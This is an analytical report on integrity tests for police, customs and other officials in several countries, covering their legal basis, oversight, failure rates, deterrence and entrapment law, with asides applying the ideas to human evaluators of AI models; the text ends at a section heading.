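The consequences of failing a test depend on the country. In New York, officers charged with a crime are entitled to see the evidence, and Campisi said that most of them pleaded guilty and resigned once they knew about the video. In Romania, a failed test cannot be used as evidence in court, but it gives a prosecutor grounds to authorise an undercover operation that can produce admissible evidence.

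In Moldova, failing a test can lead only to disciplinary action, although this may mean dismissal and a five-year ban from public office. Under the Hungarian law printed in the Central Anti-Corruption Bureau's bulletin, a breach found during a test can lead to a criminal case but not to disciplinary proceedings. If no criminal case follows, the agency must destroy most of the data within 30 days. Hungary also tells people that they were tested, within 15 working days of the test's end. This gives them a chance to object, which New York's secrecy does not, but it also shows them what a test looks like.

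### Tests in customs

Customs work is well suited to staged bribes. Officers often have wide discretion to inspect or release a shipment, and the importer cannot take the goods to a competing office. Many officers work at remote border posts with little supervision. An importer with urgent goods, such as a lorry full of fruit, loses money while they wait, so a small payment for a quick release may suit both sides. A company that needs an official's approval before it can sell a new AI model would be in a similar position, with far more money at stake.

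U4 argues that an agency could easily simulate a bribe offer to a customs official. It notes that little has been written about testing in customs, and it argues largely from the features of customs work. Those features can also make testing harder. Supervision is weak at remote posts, but tests there are more expensive, and an unfamiliar importer may attract attention at a quiet crossing.

The scenario should depend on the kind of corruption the agency suspects. In collusive corruption, a trader and an official cheat the state together, for example by evading duty, so a tester can pose as the trader and make an offer. In abusive corruption, the official extorts money from the trader, so the tester should behave like an ordinary client and wait for a demand.

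US Customs and Border Protection had a higher rate of officers arrested for corruption than any other federal law enforcement agency, according to a 2015 report cited by U4. Arrests partly reflect how hard an agency looks for corruption, so this does not prove that its officers were the most corrupt.

Australia extended integrity testing to customs and border officers in 2012. It allows only targeted tests, which require a reasonable suspicion that the person has committed, is committing or is likely to commit an offence punishable by at least 12 months in prison. This protects most staff from being tested, but it also prevents agencies from using tests to estimate how common corruption is among people nobody suspects.

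Moldova's integrity tests cover all public institutions, including customs. Anti-corruption officers pose as members of the public who need a service. The National Anti-corruption Centre held 472 training sessions on how to respond to a bribe offer, so officials could hardly claim not to know what to do.

The Kenya Revenue Authority, which collects taxes and customs duties, uses its tests mainly to find officers who demand bribes. One undercover operation led to an official's arrest. A committee decides which officers have shown high integrity, and its decisions can affect their careers. Most of the committee's members come from the authority's own departments, such as human resources and investigations, but one comes from the national anti-corruption commission.

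### Who approves the tests, and who watches the testers?

A secret testing unit is open to serious abuse. Its staff might test a personal enemy repeatedly until he makes a mistake, or avoid testing a friend. A minister might use the unit to get rid of an inconvenient official. Countries differ in who they make responsible for preventing such abuses.

| System | Who approves a test | Who else checks |
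|---|---|---|
| New York | Internal Affairs, which informs prosecutors | A standing city commission |
| Hungary | A prosecutor | The same prosecution service, after the test |
| Czechia | A prosecutor | Parliament oversees the inspectorate |
| Romania since 2011 | The head of the ministry's anti-corruption directorate | A prosecutor, if the test reveals a possible crime |
| Moldova since 2018 | A court | A court confirms the results |
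| Australia | The head of the agency, or an independent integrity commission for corruption offences | The same commission receives quarterly reports |

Romania is the clearest example of the risks of testing staff under secret rules. Before 2011, its interior ministry ran tests under classified orders from the minister, and the people who might be tested had little or no access to the rules. Mandić and Djordjević date the tests from 2002, while the anti-corruption directorate that runs them gives 2009. During Romania's integration into the European Union, critics objected to the secrecy and to the scope for misuse. An officer who could not read the rules could hardly show that a tester had broken them, and the minister who wrote the rules was in charge of both the testers and the tested. An AI company that secretly tested its own safety staff under unpublished rules would recreate this arrangement,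 and might be tempted to use the tests against employees who raised objections.

The 2011 reform reduced the secrecy around the programme by putting the principles into a law and the procedure into a public order. Testers may not provoke anyone into an offence. They must write a plan for each test and choose which categories of staff to test according to risk. If they already have evidence against a particular person, they must take it to a prosecutor instead of running a test, which makes it harder to use the programme against a chosen individual. They must also consider whether a milder measure, such as rotating staff between posts, would achieve the same purpose. But the reform did less to make the testers independent, because the directorate still belongs to the ministry and its head approves the plans without a prosecutor.

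Hungary's main safeguard is that a prosecutor must approve each test in advance. The head of the testing agency sends the prosecutor the order and a detailed plan, and the prosecutor has two working days to approve or refuse. The plan must identify the person or unit being tested and give the reason. It also describes the situation, names the testers and lists any offence they intend to commit as part of their cover, such as breaking a traffic rule. Nobody may face more than three tests in a calendar year, and a test may last no longer than 15 days, with one extension of up to 15 more.

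These rules guard against harassment and against testing on a whim. Two days leave little time to investigate the agency's claims, so the prosecutor depends on its honesty. Under the criminal code, an official who puts false information in the order can go to prison for up to three years, as can one who runs a test without approval or goes beyond what was approved. Both face up to five years if the offence does serious harm.

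Czechia also requires a prosecutor's approval, but its distinctive safeguard is that the testers work outside the services they test. The General Inspection of Security Forces has tested police, prison and customs staff since 2012, when it replaced separate inspections inside the three services. It belongs to no ministry, and its director reports to the prime minister. A police chief therefore cannot order a test of a rival or quietly drop one that might embarrass the force. Journalists and other citizens can also request tests. In 2018 the inspectorate received 56 requests and carried out 40 tests.

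Even when the inspectors are independent of the police, someone has to test them too. The Czech inspectorate investigates crimes by its own staff. In Moldova, the National Anti-corruption Centre tests other officials, and a separate agency, the Intelligence and Security Service, tests the Centre's employees.

New York relies more on reviewing tests afterwards. No special law governs its tests, but the city created the Commission to Combat Police Corruption in 1995 to monitor the department. In its *Sixth Annual Report* (2001), the commission argued that a permanent body has an advantage over an inquiry that closes after publishing its findings, because it can check later whether anything has changed. Its work on integrity tests supports this. It had the programme reviewed in 1996, looked again at tests from 1998 and 1999, and found stale scenarios and missing tapes, which a prosecutor approving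 one plan at a time might have overlooked.

The commission's weakness is that it can mostly only watch and advise, and generally cannot investigate corruption itself. According to its *Twenty-Second Annual Report of the Commission* (2025), its members and staff attended 39 meetings in 2023 at which Internal Affairs groups presented their most serious cases, and it reviewed 35 investigations closed that year. The commission also attends briefings for the police commissioner, where the bureau typically presents two current cases. The commission's executive director used to choose these cases, but the bureau has had the final say since the middle of 2023.

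The bureau also remains under the police commissioner's control. One commissioner resigned in September 2024, soon after federal authorities reportedly executed a warrant at his home. Under a successor appointed that November, the department removed the bureau's chief and transferred everyone in the unit that investigates high-ranking staff. The monitoring commission welcomed the new leadership and did not suggest that the changes were improper. But the changes show how quickly the head of a police force can replace the people who investigate its leaders.

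Outside monitoring can also be narrower. In Oakland, California, a legal settlement requires the police to have a policy on integrity tests for employees with repeated allegations against them. The Oakland Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection / Evaluation Compliance Report* (2025) examined whether the department had written such a policy and was following it. An inspection like this can catch a testing unit that ignores its own rules, but it offers little protection if the rules are bad.

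## Do integrity tests catch corrupt officials?

Targeted tests catch corrupt officials. In New York and New South Wales in the 1990s, officials failed about a third of these tests. Random tests hardly ever caught anyone committing a crime. These results don't show how many corrupt officials passed, because nobody has an independent list of who was corrupt.

The published figures are patchy and mostly old. U4 collected all the figures in this table except New York's 2002 count, which Baker and McGinty (2010) took from internal police reports for a New York Times article.

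| Programme | Kind of test | Tests | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 1996 | Random | 355 | No criminal failures, 7 procedural |
| New York, 1996 | Targeted | 45 | 12 criminal failures, 1 procedural |
| New York, 2002 | Both | 486 | 15 criminal failures, 36 procedural, 3 supervisory |
| New South Wales, 1996–99 | Targeted | 90 | 37% failed |
| Romania, 2007–10 | Both | 118 | 28% failed |
| Romania, 2011–13 | Both | 206 | 16% failed |
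| Hungary, about ten years | Both | 8,830 | 137 proceedings, 83 final judgments |
| Hungary, 2022 | Both | 278 | 13 prosecutions |

### Targeted tests

According to KPMG's review of the New York programme, 12 of the 45 targeted tests in 1996 (27%) ended in a criminal failure. That is a high rate for a single staged event, since a corrupt officer may let an opportunity pass for many reasons, such as being in a hurry or having an honest colleague nearby.

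New South Wales modelled its programme on New York's but ran only targeted tests. It carried out 90 operations, though sources disagree about when. DCAF places them all in 1999, citing Prenzler and Ronken's *Police Integrity Testing in Australia* (2001). U4 draws on the same article but gives the period as 1996 to 1999, and the Parliament of Australia's inquiry refers to operations "until 1999". The longer period is almost certainly right, so the force ran a few dozen operations a year at most.

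About 33 of the 90 operations ended in a failure and 24 in a pass. About 11 led to further investigation, and about 22 were inconclusive or stopped early. The failure rate is therefore 37% of all operations, but 58% of those that ended in a pass or failure. An agency that wanted its programme to look successful could truthfully report the higher figure.

The failed tests led to 51 criminal charges, for offences including assault, embezzlement and possession of drugs or prohibited weapons. Only 54% of the charges were against police officers. The rest were split equally between civilians and non-police staff, so the operations also exposed people around the suspected officers.

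Tests aimed at suspect officers do not always have a high failure rate. In New York, undercover officers verbally abused the police who came to the scene to test whether they would stay calm. These tests usually focused on officers with a reputation for losing their temper, yet only four officers failed in roughly 90 staged incidents over 12 months, according to City Journal. The magazine treated this as good news about the police, and it may be, but a single test will often miss people who misbehave only sometimes. An officer who hits somebody once a year could easily stay calm through one staged insult.

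Prenzler and Ronken asked all eight Australian police agencies about testing and found three that ran targeted tests. They concluded that the success of these programmes suggested targeted testing might be essential, and questioned whether forces without it could hold their officers to account. The New South Wales results fit that view, but they lack a comparison group. Without the tests, investigators would probably still have caught some of the officers who failed, but nobody knows how many.

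Tests also uncover only a small part of the police misconduct that comes to light. In 2002, New York's Internal Affairs Bureau investigated 1,035 serious complaints, about 350 of them concerning stolen property, according to Campisi's talk, as recorded by Newham. The bureau's tests produced 15 criminal failures that year. Police forces arrested an average of 119 New York officers a year between 1992 and 2008, though this includes arrests for off-duty crimes that integrity tests would be unlikely to detect.

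### Random tests

Random tests in New York rarely found corrupt officers, though in principle they could catch one whom nobody suspected. KPMG's 355 random tests put 762 officers into staged situations, and none committed a crime. KPMG concluded that random testing had largely failed to identify corrupt officers and that its benefits did not justify its cost.

The NYPD then shifted towards targeted tests, according to the Australian inquiry, but kept running random ones. A 2016 study cited by U4 reported 500 to 600 random tests and 25 to 30 targeted ones a year, with only a few officers failing the random tests each year. None of the eight Australian agencies ran random integrity tests when Prenzler and Ronken surveyed them. A decade later the Parliament of Australia inquiry recommended targeted tests as the preferred method for national law enforcement agencies.

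New York's later totals are hard to interpret because the department deliberately withholds them. Baker and McGinty reviewed 16 annual reports and found only three that gave both the number of tests and the number of failures. The latest of these, for 2002, appears to be the most recent public count of both. That year, 54 of 486 tests (11%) ended in failure, but only 15 (3% of all tests) ended in criminal failure.

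In August 2003, Campisi gave a different total of close to 1,000 tests a year, with 12 or 13 criminal failures, 23 to 30 procedural failures and six or seven failures by supervisors. His failure counts are similar to those for 2002, but he reported about twice as many tests. He may have been counting officers rather than tests. The random tests of 1996 involved just over two officers each, and at that ratio 486 tests would involve about 1,040 people. Neither total separates random tests from targeted ones, so neither can replace KPMG's figures.

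### Why the two failure rates are not comparable

The 27% failure rate among suspected officers in 1996 depends on both how many of them were corrupt and how many of those the tests caught, so it doesn't show that 27% were corrupt or that the rest of the force was clean. The rate would be the same if 90% of the suspects were corrupt and the tests caught 30% of them, or if 30% were corrupt and the tests caught 90% of them. In the first case most of the officers who passed would be corrupt, and in the second almost none would be.

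Both quantities are probably higher in targeted tests. Investigators choose people who are more likely to be corrupt, and someone who has already taken bribes is likely to do so again. They can also tailor the scenario to the suspect. We would therefore expect targeted tests to have a higher failure rate even if the random tests were working well.

The failure rate on random tests also doesn't describe a whole police force. New York prefers to test in risky places, which should push the rate above the force's average, while simple and familiar scenarios should push it down. Nobody has measured either effect, so we can't correct for them.

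Romania's figures show how a change in who is tested could affect the failure rate. Between 2007 and 2010, 38 of the 136 employees tested (28%) failed, and 31 of them faced corruption charges. Between 2011 and 2013, 16% of 239 employees failed. U4 suggests that the lower rate may reflect deterrence, but a 2011 reform also sent cases with existing evidence to prosecutors instead of testers. This would remove some of the people most likely to fail, so the rate could drop even if nobody had become more honest.

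Agencies also count failures differently. New York's totals include officers who broke a recording rule, while the Hungarian figures cover only cases that led to legal proceedings. An officer who forgot to list some property would count as a failure in New York but probably not in Hungary.

### When the officer knows it is a test

The Commission to Combat Police Corruption thought that officers might recognise the scenarios in New York's routine random tests, and the police department answered that even recognisable tests deter misconduct. But a test that officers recognise cannot detect misconduct, because a thief who knows he is being watched will hand in the money. The commission also warned that a test would deter less if repetition made it recognisable.

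Corrupt officers are probably better than honest ones at recognising tests, because officers who plan to steal have more reason to look for cameras and ask colleagues about past stings. If so, the tests that officers recognise are disproportionately those given to the people the agency wants to find.

An officer can also defeat a test without recognising it, by taking precautions that work against both real witnesses and undercover agents. Police in Moldova, for example, tried to cover the cameras in their cars to stop them recording bribes, including when undercover agents were involved.

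An agency could estimate how often people recognise its tests by asking them afterwards. New York cannot easily do this because it keeps passed tests secret. Hungary could ask, because it tells people that they were tested. Some people would claim to have spotted a test that had fooled them, particularly if they had failed it, so the agency would need to check their answers against the recording.

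### How much does a clean result prove?

A run of passes does limit how common failure could be. Suppose that each of *n* people has the same probability *p* of failing and that their results are independent. The probability that nobody fails is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls as *p* rises, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is usually taken to be the value of *p* at which it drops to 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

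For the 762 New York officers with no criminal failures, the bound is 3/762, or 0.39%. The NYPD had about 55,000 officers by Campisi's count in 2003. At a rate of 0.39%, more than 200 of them would have committed a crime in such a test.

Even this limit is too optimistic. If half of the officers recognised the test, only 381 results are informative and the limit doubles to 0.79%. This assumes that honest and corrupt officers were equally likely to recognise the test. If corrupt officers were more likely to, the limit is higher still. The results were also not fully independent, because officers often work in pairs and one who might steal when alone may not do so in front of a partner. Counting each of the 355 tests as one result gives a limit of 0.85%, or about 1.7% if officers recognised half of the tests.

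Drug tests offer a useful comparison because they do not depend on a convincing story. In 1996 the NYPD ran 16,194 random drug tests, and 61 officers (0.38%) failed, according to Baker and McGinty. If the department had tested only 762 officers, it could have expected about three failures, with roughly a 6% chance of finding none. So a clean result from 762 people is possible, though unlikely, even when the failure rate is high enough to produce dozens of failures in a larger programme.

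Campisi remarked that even if only 1% of the department were prone to serious misconduct or corruption, that would still be 550 people. KPMG's finding of no criminal failures among the 762 officers doesn't rule out Campisi's 1%, provided that the tests missed most of the corrupt officers. If 1% of the 762 would have stolen, the chance of seeing no criminal failures would have been about one in 2,000 if every test had worked on them, but about 10% if the tests caught only 30% of them.

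The bound also applies only to the temptation in the test. An officer who leaves $40 in a stranger's car might still accept $10,000 to lose a piece of evidence. Small groups give a weaker bound. For an institute with 100 AI evaluators, a clean result would give a bound of 3%, even if none of them recognised the test.

### False failures

Testing many people who are mostly honest creates the opposite problem, because even a small error rate can produce more false failures than true ones. Suppose an agency tests 1,000 people, 20 of whom (2%) would take a corrupt offer. If the test catches 30% of those 20 and wrongly fails 1% of the other 980, six corruptible people and about ten honest people fail. The other 14 corruptible people pass.

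The calculation assumes these inputs and that each person takes one test. The 1% error rate is plausible. KPMG's random tests produced seven procedural failures among 762 officers, or 0.9% if each involved one officer. New York did not count those as corruption, but if an agency treated every broken rule as proof of dishonesty, most of them would be false failures.

The 2% base rate may be too high for police officers in simple tests. If a test catches 30% of corrupt officers, 0.6% of everyone tested should fail, which is above the 0.39% limit from New York. But with a lower base rate, a larger share of the failures would be false. At 1%, the same test would produce three true failures and about ten false ones per 1,000 people tested.

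Reducing the error rate or testing only suspects would help, as the table shows. In each row, a hypothetical agency tests 1,000 people and catches 30% of the corruptible ones.

| Base rate | Share of the others who fail | True failures | False failures | Share of failures that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 6 | 10 | 38% |
| 2% | 0.1% | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| 50% | 1% | 150 | 5 | 97% |

The agency could achieve the figures in the second row by counting only unmistakable acts, such as an officer recorded pocketing cash. This would be harder with AI evaluators, because a softened finding is weak evidence of corruption unless the evaluator also accepted an improper offer.

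The last row shows why a failure is much more convincing when the officer was already under suspicion. The same is true of minor breaches. Philip Moss, then Australia's Integrity Commissioner, told the parliamentary inquiry that when investigators suspected corruption but could not prove it, a test might expose a lesser offence for which the agency could discipline the officer. That can be a reasonable use of a targeted test if the breach is real and serious enough to punish by itself. In a random test, the same breach is much more likely to be ordinary carelessness.

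Passing a test proves much less than failing one, and a test that catches only 30% of corrupt people cannot clear a suspect. Under the assumptions in the last row, a suspect who passes still has a 41% chance of being corruptible, down from 50%. After three independent passes, the chance would be about 26%. An employer might reasonably drop an investigation at that point for lack of evidence, but would be unwise to give that person sole control over an important decision based on the tests.

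### Why the tests mostly reach junior staff

Hungary's programme is by far the largest of those with published results. Of its 8,830 tests, 1.6% led to criminal or administrative proceedings and 0.9% to a final court judgment. In 2022 the National Protective Service ran 278 tests, down from an earlier average of almost 900 a year, and 13 (4.7%) resulted in prosecutions. The higher rate may mean that the service had become better at choosing whom to test, but the evidence is weak because there were only 13 cases and the 1.6% figure includes administrative proceedings as well as criminal ones.

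A programme can run a few thousand integrity tests without testing the most powerful officials. Traffic officers are easy to test because they meet strangers all day and can decide alone whether to issue a fine. A tester needs only a car and a minor offence, and can repeat the scenario the following week with a different patrol. Senior officials are harder to test because they meet fewer strangers, can check who those strangers are, and often share decisions with colleagues. A bribe at that level may also take months to arrange and may come as a job after retirement.

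Integrity tests can make junior staff look like the main problem. In Czechia, tests showed that traffic police were disproportionately involved in integrity violations, and the authorities responded with a broad anti-corruption campaign aimed at them. The traffic police may well have been the worst offenders, but they would also stand out if they were just the easiest to test. Jim Torr of the Australian Federal Police Association told the parliamentary inquiry that the risk was greatest at the top of organisations. His association opposed the tests, but his point does not depend on its motives, because a senior official can do more damage with one decision.

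New York's tests reach some supervisors, but the three supervisory failures in 2002 were for poor supervision, not for selling a decision. Among AI overseers, an operator or junior code reviewer who makes many small decisions alone is most like a traffic officer. The few executives who decide whether to release a model would be much harder to test, and an offer to one of them could be worth far more.

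Hungarian law has allowed integrity tests of almost all government staff since 2021, with the defence ministry as the main exception. But GRECO, the Council of Europe's anti-corruption body, reported in 2023 that the tests appeared to be aimed mainly at low-level officials, especially border and traffic police, according to U4. The tests had uncovered a significant number of corruption cases, most of them petty.

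## Do integrity tests deter corruption and increase reporting?

Integrity tests probably make officials report more of the bribe offers they receive. The tests may also make officials take fewer bribes, but this is less certain because the main evidence comes from New York and Moldova, which both introduced other measures at about the same time.

### Why the possibility of a test matters

Suppose a trader offers a customs officer a bribe. Let *B* be the value of the bribe, *L* what the officer would lose if caught, and *q* the probability that the offer is a test. For simplicity, assume that real bribes never come to light and that an officer who fails a test has to return the money. The expected value of accepting is then (1 − *q*)*B* − *qL*. This is negative when *q* is greater than *B*/(*B* + *L*), so an officer who cared only about money would refuse.

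If losing the job would cost an officer $200,000, a 0.5% chance that the offer is a test is enough to make a $1,000 bribe a bad deal. For a $200,000 bribe, the chance would have to be 50%. So tests should deter small bribes much more easily than large ones. This is a drawback when testing AI overseers, since approval of a new model can be worth a great deal to its developer.

AI overseers may be easier to deter in another respect, because *q* is the share of offers that are tests, not the share of staff who are tested. Ten staged offers a year would bring *q* to about 1% at a border post where traders make 1,000 real offers a year, but to 91% at an institute where evaluators receive one. This works only if the staged offers resemble the real one. An evaluator who has dealt with the same company manager for years can be fairly sure that a hint from him is not a test.

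The same reasoning applies to reporting. Without tests, an official can turn down a bribe and say nothing, which avoids paperwork and trouble with colleagues. Moldovan law requires officials to immediately report any attempt to involve them in corruption, and the tests check whether they do, according to the National Anti-corruption Centre's *Raport cu privire la implementarea Legii nr.325/23.12.2013* (2025). Under such a rule, an official who suspects a test is safest if he refuses and reports. This is true even if he would have taken the money from a real briber, so a report is only weak evidence of his honesty.

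Under coercion, refusing can also bring harm if the threat is real. An overseer facing blackmail may think the threat is probably a test and still give in, if exposure of the secret would do more damage than losing the job. The evidence from police and customs agencies concerns bribes and theft, so it can't show how much integrity tests would deter overseers from giving in to threats.

### What officers in New York believed

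Tests can deter only people who expect them. When Columbia University surveyed NYPD officers, they generally believed that the Internal Affairs Bureau ran about 6,000 integrity tests a year. Campisi, who described the survey in the talk recorded by Newham, put the actual number closer to 1,000. The gap may have been even larger, since the bureau's report for 2002 counted only 486 tests. In a department of 55,000, the officers' estimate amounts to one test a year for about every nine officers, and Campisi's to one for every 55.

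The bureau encouraged this mistake by keeping the number secret and letting rumours spread. When the head of a police union complained about the tests, the bureau told him it would run more. He then threatened to warn his members about the tests and tell them to always follow the regulations. Campisi said the bureau was happy for that message to get out.

The survey is good evidence that a modest programme can seem much bigger than it is, but it measured beliefs rather than conduct. Corrupt officers may expect many tests and still think they would recognise one. DCAF cites the criminologist Ross Homel's point that many of them consider themselves too smart to be caught. A small organisation might also struggle to create the same impression. In an institute with 100 evaluators who all know each other, people would talk and soon know roughly how often tests took place.

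### Moldova's surge in reports

DCAF writes that officers in New York reported substantially more attempts to bribe them after testing began, but it gives no figures. Moldova's National Anti-corruption Centre began sending out undercover testers on 14 August 2014. According to U4, public officials reported 18 bribe offers and other attempts at undue influence in the seven and a half months before that, and 158 in the remaining four and a half months of the year. The monthly average rose from 2.4 to about 35.

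The customs service made 59 of the 176 reports in 2014, more than any other institution. The interior ministry made 41, the civil registration offices 19 and the anti-corruption centre itself 17. These figures include reports made before the tests began that year, but there were only 18 of those across all institutions, so at least 41 of the 59 customs reports came afterwards.

Tilman Hoppe, a former judge who has advised the Council of Europe and the World Bank on corruption, thinks the tests caused the surge. He writes in *Corruption* that officials hesitated to ask for bribes because any citizen might be a tester, and began reporting citizens' offers because they suspected the offers were tests. Citizens then stopped making offers, he says, because officials were reporting them.

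The timing supports him, because he says that reports soared within days of the start, which a gradual change in attitudes would be hard put to explain. But the centre also trained officials to respond to bribe offers, in 472 sessions. Litra (2015) writes in *Moldova*, a country report for the democracy organisation Freedom House, that about 7,000 people took part and that the centre sent official letters about the coming tests to about 1,000 public institutions. An official who had just learned how to report an offer, and that the law required it, might have reported the next one even if no tests had followed. Moldova had no control group of offices that received the training without the tests, so nobody can separate the two effects.

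The judges provide the closest thing to a comparison of reporting with and without the risk of a test. According to Hoppe, they reported bribe offers for the first time in Moldova's history, then largely stopped when they found out that the law on testing did not apply to them. They presumably still knew how to make a report, but they no longer expected to be tested. This is the best available evidence that the tests mattered, but it is weak, because U4 lists only six reports from courts in 2014, and a change in so few reports could easily be due to chance.

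It is also unclear how many of the 158 reports concerned genuine offers. The total may include reports of bribes offered by testers, which neither U4 nor Hoppe separates from the rest. Nor do they know how many bribes Moldovans offered, so we can't tell from the surge whether officials were reporting most offers or only a tiny fraction.

DCAF gives a very different figure for Moldova, a 58% rise in internal reports of corruption after testing was introduced. It cites the 2013 annual report of Moldova's National Integrity Commission. The tests did not start until August 2014, so a report on 2013 could not have measured their effect. The commission also had a different job, checking officials' declared assets and looking for conflicts of interest. The 58% may describe some earlier change, or DCAF may have cited the wrong document, but in either case the figure can't be used as evidence about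 integrity tests.

### Did Moldovan officials take fewer bribes?

The centre's deputy director, Cristina Tarna, said the preliminary findings confirmed endemic corruption. According to Litra, half of the officials tested took the bribe, and in some areas all of them did. The centre had already announced the tests, written to the institutions and trained thousands of staff. There is no earlier figure for comparison, so the failure rate might have been even higher without these warnings. But a programme can produce a surge of reports while a large share of officials continue to accept bribes.

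One explanation for the two results is that officials who had always refused bribes without reporting them began to report them, while many who had always accepted bribes carried on. If so, the tests mainly increased reporting by honest officials and did less to change how corrupt officials behaved. The added reports would still help investigators identify who is offering bribes, but this would not be the deterrence that Hoppe describes.

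Later tests also suggest that deterrence was incomplete, even more than five years after Moldova introduced integrity testing. In January 2020 a court in Chişinău assessed the results for 28 employees of the Environmental Protection Inspectorate. Nine had failed by taking bribes, four had passed and the other 15 results were inconclusive. The nine had to repay a total of 16,808 lei, or about 1,870 lei each. Centrul Național Anticorupție had chosen the inspectorate partly because its staff had a record of corruption, so the results do not represent Moldovan officials in general. The threat of a test may also have weakened by then, because Moldova had to amend its testing law in 2016 after a constitutional ruling.

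Reports of bribery can also rise for other reasons. Interior ministry staff reported 31 bribe attempts in the first half of 2021 and 469 in the first half of 2026, according to Radio Moldova's *Police report over 460 attempted bribery cases as officers increasingly refuse bribes* (2026). This fifteenfold rise was about as large as the one in 2014 but took five years. In Moldpres' *Around 500 attempts to bribe reported by police officers* (2026), the interior minister, Daniella Misail-Nichitin, credited body cameras and integrity training. Neither account mentions integrity tests, although some may have taken place during the period.

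Body cameras could affect reporting in much the same way as integrity tests, because an officer who ignores a bribe offer on camera leaves evidence that he failed to report it. Cameras have the advantage of recording real offers as well as staged ones.

Bribery may have become more common, or officers may be reporting a larger share of it, so the figures don't support the ministry's claim that the rise proves its officers' integrity. In April 2026, during the period with the most reports, the authorities arrested a department head and five other employees of one Chişinău police inspectorate. Radio Moldova reported that they allegedly took bribes of $3,000 to $10,000 from people involved with drugs. The calculation above suggests that bribes this large would be harder to deter than a motorist's small bribe.

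### New York's fall in complaints

Campisi said complaints of serious misconduct and corruption had fallen by 50% over the ten years to 2003. The department had grown by 42% in that time, mainly by absorbing other city forces such as the transit and housing police. If both figures are right and the counts are comparable, complaints per officer fell by about 65%.

This is a large improvement, but integrity tests were only one of many changes. After the Mollen Commission, New York rebuilt its Internal Affairs Bureau, put investigators on call around the clock and set up an outside monitor. Recruits had a week of training on ethics, force and discipline, and had to score 100% in exams on using force and on ethical dilemmas. The department also began to test recruits and newly promoted or transferred officers for drugs, and aimed to randomly test at least 20% of all officers each year.

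Some details in Campisi's account suggest that these other changes caused much of the improvement. Shooting incidents fell by 60%, more than complaints did, and tests that leave cash in a car are unlikely to explain that. Allegations involving drugs fell after the drug tests began. But theft allegations had risen in the 18 months before he spoke, even though theft is the offence that the bureau's scenarios most often test for. The figures show no sign of a strong deterrent effect on theft, though there might have been more of it without the tests.

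Complaints are also a poor measure of bribery, because neither the officer nor the person paying the bribe wants to report it. Complaints could therefore fall without any change in bribery, and tests that prevented a lot of bribery might have little effect on complaints.

### Officials who adapt

A corrupt official who fears a test can look for victims who are unlikely to be testers. In Hungary, some traffic police reportedly began extorting bribes from foreign drivers more often, because they thought undercover officials were less likely to be foreign. If so, the tests shifted some of the corruption onto visitors, who probably found it harder to complain, and may not have reduced the total amount.

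The evidence for this is thin. U4 cites a 2012 study by the Centre for the Study of Democracy, which doesn't provide enough information to estimate how many drivers were affected. U4 also says Hungary introduced integrity testing in 2012, so the officers either adapted very quickly or were reacting to an earlier scheme. The behaviour is still plausible, and an agency could respond by hiring testers who have foreign accents and drive cars with foreign number plates.

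The Moldovan officers who covered their car cameras are a weaker example, and DCAF heard about them second-hand, from participants at a 2016 workshop. The officers adapted to the surveillance they could see but still took bribes from undercover agents they failed to recognise.

AI overseers could adapt to integrity tests by changing whom they trust. If an evaluator's employer tests her with emails from strangers, she may learn to report every stranger, and so build an excellent reporting record, while remaining open to a quiet suggestion from a former colleague who now works at an AI company. The employer could reduce this problem by varying who makes the test offers, though it can't easily recruit her friends to make them.

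### What simulated phishing adds

There seems to be no published trial in which an agency introduced integrity tests in some randomly chosen offices and compared them with the rest. The closest evidence is research on simulated phishing, in which an employer secretly sends its staff fake emails designed to make them click on a harmful link or give away a password. These exercises resemble random integrity tests because they are staged, secret and part of ordinary work, and they are cheap enough for researchers to run with thousands of people.

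*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest trials, in which researchers sent ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a California hospital system. They randomly assigned employees to receive no training or one of several kinds of training after clicking a bad link. On average, the trained groups' failure rate in later simulations was only about 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group's. Employees who had recently completed the annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

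The choice of email mattered far more than the training. Fewer than 2% of recipients fell for a message about updating a password, but about 30% fell for one about holiday policy. Responses to bribes probably vary in a similar way, so the pass rate for one offer would be a poor guide to how staff would respond to another.

An earlier experiment had more encouraging results for reporting. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2022) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and gave them a button for reporting suspicious emails. Training after a failed simulation did not make employees more resistant to phishing, and may have made some more likely to fall for later emails. But employees kept using the button throughout the experiment, and together they identified new phishing campaigns quickly. An easy way to report may therefore be worth having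 even if the tests do not make individuals more careful.

These results leave open whether integrity tests deter corruption. Every group in the San Diego trial received the fake emails, so the comparison measured the effect of the training, not of knowing that tests take place. The stakes were also lower than in an integrity test, since an employee who clicked on a link might have to look at a training page, while an official who takes a bribe from a tester can lose their career.

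The larger difference is that somebody who accepts a bribe understands the offer and chooses to take it, while somebody who clicks on a phishing link has usually been deceived and gains nothing. Threatening to punish people for clicking can therefore do little except make them more careful. A fake email can test whether an evaluator notices and reports a suspicious message. To learn whether she would sell a decision, her employer would have to make her an offer that she understood and had a reason to want.

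## When does an integrity test become entrapment?

An evaluator may have good reason to use an offer that a court would call entrapment, which means causing a person to commit an offence they would not otherwise have committed. Courts generally accept that the police may set some traps, but they disagree about how to tell a fair trap from an unfair one.

Federal courts in the United States mainly ask whether the defendant was already disposed to commit the crime. Lawyers call this the subjective approach, because it depends on the defendant's state of mind. Courts in Canada and England follow a more objective approach, asking whether the police did more than offer an ordinary opportunity. The difference matters most for someone who takes bribes regularly. An American jury could convict him however hard the agents had pushed, whereas a Canadian judge might stop the case because of the pushing.

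The consequences also vary, as the House of Lords explained in *R v Looseley* (2001), when it was still the United Kingdom's highest court.

| Court | Main question | What happens if there was entrapment |
|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Was the defendant disposed to commit the crime before agents approached? | The jury acquits |
| Canada | Did the police have grounds to offer an opportunity, and did they do no more than that? | The judge halts the case |
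| England and Wales | Did the police offer more than an unexceptional opportunity? | The judge halts the case or excludes the evidence |
| Australia | Did unlawful or improper police conduct bring about the offence? | The judge may exclude the evidence |
| European Court of Human Rights | Did the investigators remain essentially passive? | A conviction based on the evidence is unfair |

### How far the agents went

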